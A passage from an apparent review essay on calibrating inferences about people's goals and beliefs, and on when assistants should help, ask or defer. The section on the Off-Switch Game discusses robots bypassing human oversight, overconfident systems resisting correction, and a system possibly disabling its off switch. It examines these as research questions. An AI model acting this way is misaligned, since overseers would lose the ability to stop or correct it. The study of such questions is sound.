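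Shekhar and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with three options. In one, by Li and Ma, the difference between the two highest posteriors predicted confidence better than the highest posterior or entropy. In the other, by Comay and colleagues, the best predictor was the highest posterior minus the average of the rest. The best rule differed among the three experiments, but in each of them a rule that compares the options predicted confidence better than the posterior of the chosen option alone. The claim that people use raw evidence instead of probabilities is less well supported, because the two earlier experiments didn't test it and the digit experiment relies on RTNet resembling human vision.

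The choice of rule affects which scenes people should find harder. Suppose an observer's posteriors for three goals are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in one scene and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in another:

| | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the leading goal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Difference between the top two | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.30 | 1.37 |

An observer who judges confidence by the posterior probability of the leading goal will be equally confident in both scenes. One who judges it by the difference between the probabilities of the top two goals will be more confident in the second scene, even though its entropy is higher. If people judge their confidence in either of these ways, a machine whose entropy perfectly measures its uncertainty won't always be unsure in the same scenes as people. This mismatch doesn't arise when there are only two possible goals,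 because all three measures then rank scenes in the same order.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about mental-state inference. The uncertainty in the digit task comes from a noisy image, whereas someone watching the food-truck student can see everything clearly and is uncertain because several desires would explain the same walk. The ratings also differ, since participants in the digit experiment said how sure they were of their own choice, while those in the classic studies rated each goal or belief separately. People might give sensible probabilities for each goal even if their overall feeling of confidence depends on the gap between the two most likely goals.

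There is some evidence that people's confidence in their judgments of others depends on more than their evidence about the person being judged. According to Josh's summary, *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences* (Long, Catmur, Fleming and Bird, 2025) found that people's confidence in their judgments of someone's personality depends on how similar to themselves they think the person is, and on how well they know themselves. Similarity can be real evidence, since people who are alike in one way are often alike in others. But someone who wrongly thinks a stranger is just like them will be confident for a bad reason.

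Confidence that isn't a posterior probability can still be useful. In the digit experiment, people's mean confidence was between 3.4 and 3.7 when they were right and about 2.7 when they were wrong. Ratings like these could help distinguish reliable judgments from unreliable ones, but a machine that copied them would need to check them against the correct answers before presenting them as probabilities.

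### Agents whose minds are known

Researchers can't use the classic scenes to check whether people's ratings are right, because an animated figure has no mind. They can only test whether the ratings follow from a given set of assumptions about the figure.

The problem affects even well-known tests that have an official answer. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The official answer is that Sally will look in the basket. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* argues that the correct answer may depend on what the observer knows about Sally's mind. A Sally who has learned to distrust Anne might go straight to the box. Payne and colleagues make the same point about a similar test, in which nobody knows the character's mental state.

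To measure calibration to truth, researchers need a record of agents' goals and beliefs, and one way to get it is to ask them. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, filmed people in mock interviews and compared observers' inferences with what those people reported about their own mental states. Ames and Kammrath made the same comparison with negotiators. But people can misremember or hide what they were thinking. To encourage candid answers, Swann and Gill assured the dating partners of privacy and gave those who described themselves a misleading account of the study's purpose.

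The choice of agents also affects the result. Payne and colleagues selected respondents who had given the most common pair of answers to the two questions. This made the right answers less unusual, but it means the accuracy they found applies to typical respondents. An observer who expected everyone to be typical would do better in this experiment than in everyday life.

Another way is to assign goals. Pöppel and Kopp told people which colour of exit to find, so the goals were known even though people chose their own movements. Researchers can also partly control beliefs by choosing what people see. This approach comes closest to the classic scenes, and it doesn't rely on people remembering what they wanted.

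Calibration is easier to test on simulated agents than on real ones. A program draws a goal and a belief for each agent and plans its actions, and the researchers count how often an observer's inferences are right. An exact Bayesian observer that shares the simulation's assumptions will be calibrated by construction, so good calibration shows only that its arithmetic is correct. An observer that is calibrated on simulated agents may also be miscalibrated on real ones. Suppose that half the simulated agents want A, and that those who want A are three times as likely to take a certain path as those who don't. A calibrated observer that sees an agent take this path will give a probability of 0.75 that the agent wants A. If 80% of real agents want A, the probability should be 0.92, so the observer is underconfident by 17 percentage points.

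Animations can also have a kind of correct answer if the animator's intention is on record. In *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) asked 51 people to move two triangles on a touchscreen to depict a word: mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting. Another 37 people rated how well each animation fitted each of the five words. The raters were less accurate about the first three words, which involve one character acting on the other's mental state, than about following and fighting. Accuracy was judged against the word the animator was trying to convey, so a rater's apparent mistake may be the result of the animator depicting the word poorly.

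These experiments recorded a rating for every word and which word was right, which is nearly everything needed for a reliability curve. But the researchers scored accuracy as the rating of the right word minus the average rating of the others, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose an observer in a later, six-word version of the task thinks that an animation has a 60% chance of depicting teasing and an 8% chance of depicting each of the other words. If those probabilities are right, honest ratings of 60 and 8 score 27 points on average, while rating teasing 100 and everything else 0 scores 52. A high score can therefore come from overconfident ratings as well as from good inferences, so it isn't evidence of calibration.

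### The case for matching people

Agreement with people is the right target when the aim is to model people. Baker and colleagues wanted to explain how humans understand actions, and a model that gave better answers than their participants would have explained this less well. The same applies to a program that predicts how an audience will interpret a character in a film, because its predictions are correct only if they match what the audience thinks.

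A machine that works with people also has a practical reason to match their confidence. Its users can then anticipate what it will infer and notice when something has gone wrong. If a user is 60% sure that a colleague wants the red toolbox and the machine reports 95%, the user can't tell whether the machine has detected something the user missed or is overconfident. The colleague benefits too, because someone who makes a goal obvious by human standards, perhaps by reaching toward the toolbox, can expect the machine to infer it.

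This is a good argument for predictability, but a predictable machine can still be wrong, and it can make its users' errors worse. Suppose that a user and a machine both give A a probability of 0.9 in cases where A is right 70% of the time. A user who started from even odds and treats the machine as an independent second opinion will multiply the two sets of odds, 9 to 1 each, and end up almost 99% sure. But the machine's agreement added no information, because it was designed to reproduce the user's judgments.

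The case for using human judgments as the standard is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and nobody will ever learn the answer. For example, observers may disagree about whether a remark was friendly teasing or an insult, and the speaker may not know or may not say. A model's posterior depends on a prior, a rationality parameter and a list of hypotheses that someone chose, and there may be no data to test those choices. People draw on a lifetime of experience with other people, and can consider explanations that the modeller left out. If 60 of 100 observers think the remark was teasing and 40 think it was an insult, their disagreement is a good reason not to be certain, and the split may be the best reference available.

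When 60% of observers think a remark is teasing, the chance that it is teasing may not be 60%. Observers may disagree because some of them don't know the speaker, or agree because they share a stereotype. The split is more informative if it is known how often similar observers were right in similar cases. Researchers could, for example, collect remarks whose speakers are willing to say what they meant, find out how many of the remarks were teasing when 60% of observers thought so, and use that figure for remarks that can't be checked. This would use what people know about each other while correcting for their usual errors, provided that the remarks speakers are willing to explain are similar to the ones they aren't.

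### Whose judgments to match

Human confidence also depends on which humans give the ratings and whom they are judging. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated the triangle task with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic. Each person made animations, then rated a selection of other people's. In Britain, non-autistic observers scored about 9 points lower on the mental-state animations of autistic people than on those of non-autistic people, but there was no such difference in Japan.

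Japanese observers also scored about 8 points higher than British observers overall. Because bolder ratings can raise the score, the Japanese observers may have understood the animations better or may have used more of the scale. The difference within the British group is easier to interpret because the same observers rated both kinds of animation. Schuster and colleagues found that, for at least some animations, British observers did better when the movements resembled their own. People may interpret a movement partly by how they would have moved themselves. If so, one group's ratings can be a poor standard for inferences about another group.

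People seem to have some idea of these limits, though not always an accurate one. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) reports a survey in which autistic and non-autistic people both believed they were better at reading members of their own group. The British results support this belief for non-autistic observers, but autistic observers did no better with animations by other autistic people.

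A study of teenagers' tastes, described in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026), found an even clearer mismatch. Shannon Cahalan and colleagues had people guess how much particular teenagers liked various foods and activities, and told them the real rating after each guess. Non-autistic adults made smaller errors about non-autistic teenagers than about autistic ones. Autistic teenagers showed the same pattern, although the researchers had expected them to be better at judging other autistic teenagers.

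The researchers think the reason lies in the people being judged. Autistic teenagers' preferences varied more, so knowing what is typical of the group helped less in predicting any one of them. Cahalan and colleagues measured errors, not confidence, but observers who are equally confident about both groups can't be calibrated for both. If their confidence is right for the teenagers who are easier to predict, it will be too high for the others, and a machine that matches it will be overconfident about the same people.

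## Decisions that rest on inferred goals and beliefs

An assistant that has inferred what someone probably wants can help at once, ask first or do nothing. Suppose that correct help is worth 1 and wrong help costs 3. Asking costs 0.5 in time and annoyance, but it reveals the goal, so the assistant can then help correctly. If p is the probability that the inferred goal is right, the expected values are:

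- help at once: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- ask first: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- do nothing: 0

Helping at once is best only when p is above 0.875. A system that reports a confidence of 0.9 will therefore help without asking. If it is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, it loses 0.6 on average by helping, whereas asking would have gained 0.5.

### The right order at the wrong level

A system can rank cases perfectly and still make poor decisions. Suppose an assistant watches three people, and the goals it infers for them have a 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 chance of being right. The table compares three versions of the assistant that rank the cases in the same order.

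| Version | Reported confidence | What it does | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | Helps the first person, asks the others | 1.8 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 | Helps all three at once | 0.4 |
| Underconfident | 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | Asks all three | 1.5 |

A designer could fix the overconfident version by raising its threshold from 0.875 to 0.97, but would need a record of how often the system is right at each level of confidence to know that. The new threshold would also suit only these stakes. If the penalty for wrong help is c instead of 3, helping at once is best when p is above (c + 0.5) / (c + 1). This threshold is 0.75 when c is 1, which might be the penalty for fetching the wrong cup, and 0.98 when c is 30, which might be the penalty for shredding the wrong document. With calibrated probabilities, the designer can work out the threshold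 for each task from its stakes alone.

### A helper in a simulated home

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AutoToM's inferences lead to better help. They used Online Watch-And-Help, a test from *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) set in a simulated apartment. A main agent does a chore, such as putting two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the coffee table. A helper watches, infers the goal and tries to get the chore done faster.

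Each method of inferring goals passed its hypotheses to the same planner, also by Puig and colleagues. The planner evaluates small steps that might help, such as moving one plate. It multiplies the share of hypotheses in which a step is useful by the time the step would save the main agent, then subtracts penalties for the helper's effort and for disarranging the home.

Suppose all 20 hypotheses involve a plate, but half of them put it on the kitchen table and half on the coffee table. Carrying it to the kitchen table would take the main agent 60 moves and the helper 15. Leaving out the penalty, this is worth 0.5 × 45 − 15 = 7.5. Getting the plate into the main agent's hands would take the main agent 30 moves and the helper 10, which is worth 1 × 20 − 10 = 10, so the helper hands over the plate. If 18 of the 20 hypotheses involved the kitchen table, carrying the plate there would be worth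 25.5, and the helper would do that instead.

Zhang and colleagues ran 20 episodes, five for each of four kinds of chore, and averaged three runs of each. AutoToM maintained up to 20 goal hypotheses and updated their probabilities at every step. It achieved a speedup of 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o and 6.3% for a helper that picked a goal at random. A chore that takes the main agent 100 steps alone would take about 78 with AutoToM's help and 94 with either of the others. The random helper slowed the main agent in half the episodes.

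Zhang and colleagues say that AutoToM did better because it estimated uncertainty more accurately. In their example, the helper does nothing while the leading hypotheses have probabilities of 0.34 and 0.32, and goes for a fork once one hypothesis reaches 0.81. But their design can't separate the effect of better uncertainty estimates from that of better guesses about the goal. AutoToM carried its hypotheses about the goal and their probabilities forward from step to step, while GPT-4o proposed 20 new ones each time from the current state and action. A method that makes more use of earlier evidence should guess the goal better, and better guesses would speed up the chore even if the probabilities assigned to them were inaccurate.

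Puig and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of uncertainty. A helper that considered many possible goals did better than one that acted on the single most probable goal, even though the same neural network proposed goals for both. The advantage was larger when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and so guessed less accurately, which suggests that considering several goals protects against wrong guesses. However, the helper that considered many goals also used inverse planning to discard those that didn't fit the main agent's actions. It was significantly slower without this check, so better guesses explain part of the advantage here too.

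A cleaner test would keep AutoToM's hypotheses in the same order and change only their probabilities. For example, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them turns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the helper slowed down when its probabilities became sharper or flatter, then the level of confidence would affect its speed. The true goals are on record, so researchers could also check AutoToM's calibration.

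Such a test should also vary AutoToM's rule of dropping goals with a probability below 10%. If 20 goals are equally probable, each has a probability of 5%, and the published algorithm, taken literally, drops them all. The helper would then have no goal to act on and would wait. Waiting may be sensible, but the rule doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be.

### Lowering the assumed rationality

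A system can also use uncertainty to detect when its model of a person has stopped working. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats the rationality parameter β as a measure of how well a robot's model explains someone's current movements. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. Older movements count for less over time.

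Suppose a robot considers only two values, 0.5 and 2.5, which start out equally probable, and a step toward the expected goal is worth one unit more than a step away. Three steps toward the goal raise the probability of the higher value to 0.77. Two steps away then lower it to 0.12. The robot's estimated probability that the next step will be toward the goal falls from 0.85 to 0.66, so the robot leaves the person more room.

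Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone avoided any position where it calculated a collision risk above 1%. They compared the adjustable β with fixed values of 10, which makes the drone rely almost completely on the model, and 0.05, which makes it rely on the model very little.

When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. The adaptive drone also arrived sooner. When people visited two listed goals and then an unlisted one, the three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

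These results show that adjusting β can be better than being permanently bold or cautious. They don't show that the drone's risk estimates were accurate, because Fisac and colleagues measured distance and travel time, not how often people entered areas the drone had classified as safe. The walkers in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone.

Lowering β only partly makes up for a missing hypothesis, because it makes the robot less sure of the goals on its list without adding the right one. If a person walks back to a starting point that isn't on the list, their path is quite predictable, but a robot with a low β predicts movement in almost any direction. That prediction is enough for staying out of the person's way. A robot meant to help needs to know the goal, so a falling β is a good reason to ask the person what it is.

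Such checks will still be needed even with better models of behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a theoretical analysis from 2024, finds that inferences about what people want are highly sensitive to plausible errors in the assumed model of their behaviour. It also argues that no realistic model will be free of such errors.

### Deferring to a person whose wishes are uncertain

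*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a robot can have a reason to let a person stop it when it is uncertain what that person wants. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether the plan is good for them.

With the same values as before, a good plan is worth 1, a bad one −3 and switching off 0. If the person always decides correctly and waiting is free, good plans go ahead and bad ones don't, so waiting is worth p. Acting without waiting is worth 4p − 3. At p = 0.9, waiting gains an extra 0.3, and at 0.99 it gains 0.03. The gain disappears only when the robot is certain. In general, if U is the value of the plan to the person,

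gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. The person's decision gives the robot information about U, and free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

Suppose the person makes mistakes, wrongly blocking 10% of good plans and wrongly allowing 10% of bad ones. The robot then does better acting alone if p, the probability that the plan is good, is above 0.964. A robot that estimates p at 0.99 will therefore bypass the person. If such plans are good only 90% of the time, it gains 0.60 on average, when waiting would have gained 0.78. In other cases, bypassing the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

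Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it safer can make it less useful. This supports calibrating a robot's confidence to the truth rather than to human confidence, because a robot that is as sure as a typical onlooker will defer too little if onlookers are overconfident.

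Critics have questioned several assumptions behind the result. One is that the machine loses nothing by waiting for the person's feedback. If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.1, even a flawless person is worth consulting only when p is below 0.967.

Another assumption is that the person has all the information the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user can see whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally probable, and running the code has these values:

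| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the average would rise to 2 and the user could make every decision. But Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant can defer less with limited communication than with none.

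Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an AI system might not value learning, or might value it and still not learn what people prefer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a related problem, in which programming errors give the system the wrong set of possible human values. A system that has ruled out someone's real wishes may treat an attempt to stop it as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot can learn only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

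These objections limit the result without refuting it. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer when the person is competent, informed and easy to consult, and when the system's hypotheses include what the person wants. Where a person must always be able to stop a machine, relying on the machine's uncertainty alone would be unwise.

### Asking when unsure

Many systems ask questions until the entropy of their estimate falls below a threshold, but entropy doesn't measure how useful an answer would be. If someone is equally likely to want the blue mug or the green one and would be happy with either, the entropy is 1 bit, but asking wastes their time. If an assistant is 97% sure which medicine someone needs, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, but the question is well worth asking.

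*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that directly estimates how much a clarifying question is worth. A language model generates possible user intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers a user with each intention would give and estimates how much they would improve its response. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

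In a test with ambiguous factual questions, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when they used the language model GPT-5.4-mini. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR.

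REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a first attempt can reveal what someone wants as well as a question can. Reasoning models prompted to decide for themselves whether to ask also generally asked less as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased their reasoning effort, but apparently because the extra reasoning went into writing a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request.

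Language models played the users in these experiments, so REVOIR's advantage may differ with real people. Its decisions also depend on how accurate its probabilities are. With the values from the helping example, an assistant that is 99% sure of its guess calculates that an answer would improve the outcome by only 0.04, so it doesn't ask. If its guesses are right only 60% of the time, an answer would improve the outcome by 1.6 on average.

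Whether an assistant should ask a question, and which one, depends on why it is uncertain. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that act without being told, gives the example of an assistant that might close the blinds. If it doesn't know the user's habits, it could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows their habits but can't tell what they are doing, it could ask whether they are working at the screen. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, the assistant should wait. Some users may have no fixed preference, and a single confidence value can't distinguish them from users whose preference the assistant hasn't yet learned. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having a language model give separate scores for how much the request leaves open and how confident it is in its next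 action.

Some evidence suggests that people like being asked questions. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions were more satisfied (mean rating 5.3, compared with 4.9) and felt that it understood their requirements better. Their trust did not differ significantly. They also felt less need to double-check the answers, which is a benefit only if the answers were more reliable.

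In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had people build a structure with a robot arm. The person and the robot had different views of the target. The robot kept a probability for each view the person might have, and could ask for clarification. Pairs needed fewer steps and people trusted the robot more when it had the component that inferred their view than when it didn't. The study was a pilot with five graduate students. Because the comparison removed the whole inference component, it doesn't show what the probabilities or the questions contributed.

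### Inferring a belief and failing to use it

An accurate inference helps only if the system uses it when deciding what to do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models were asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

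| Percentage correct | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below chance, so it was making a systematic error. It usually labelled people unreasonable for failing to act on facts they had no way of knowing. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but can't see the venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. It made the same mistake when it reasoned step by step.

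Reminding the models of their own answers about awareness helped much more than asking them to reason. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judgment. GPT-4o's judgment score rose only to 42.2%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

If help depends on what the person will do next, the relevant figure for GPT-5 is its 64.4% on predicting behavior, even though its 98.5% on awareness would seem to justify helping at once. With the values from the helping example, acting on predictions that are right 64.4% of the time would lose 0.42 on average. Calibration therefore has to be checked on the prediction that the decision uses. Passing the inferred probabilities to a separate planner, as Zhang and colleagues did, at least ensures that the inference affects the action.

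### Which standard a decision needs

It is enough for a machine to agree with people when the outcome depends on what people will think, such as when a delivery robot picks the route that makes its destination more obvious to passers-by.

Almost any reasonable confidence leads to a good decision when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. If the penalty for wrong help is 0.1 instead of 3, helping at once is best whenever p is above 0.55. The system that reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time then makes the right choice despite its overconfidence.

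Some decisions only require ranking inferences by how likely they are to be wrong. For example, a supervisor with time to check 10 of a robot's 100 inferences should check the least certain ones, whatever their exact probabilities. A robot's ranking that matches people's helps only if people also find the error-prone cases harder.

When a system weighs its confidence against real consequences, such as when it chooses between helping and asking or decides whether to override someone, its confidence must match how often it is right. Matching human confidence is enough only if people are well calibrated for the same kind of agent and situation. If observers are right 78% of the time when they are 90% sure, a machine that matches them perfectly will help at once and gain 0.12 on average, when asking would gain 0.5.

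A calibrated system that reports 60% confidence for everyone will always ask, and gain 0.5 each time. If it could separate the half of cases where its inference is 95% likely to be right from the half where it is 25% likely, it would help without asking in the first half, ask in the second, and gain 0.65 on average.

The probabilities must be more accurate when the stakes are higher. In the original example, helping when p is really 0.85 gains 0.4, while asking would gain 0.5, so a small error near the threshold matters little. A record of 100 cases would be enough to expose a system that reports 0.9 but is right 60% of the time. If wrong help loses 30, the threshold rises to 0.984, and helping when p is really 0.95 loses 0.55, while asking would still gain 0.5. Compared with asking, that error of about three percentage points loses more than a correct act of help gains. Detecting an error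 that small takes many more than 100 cases.
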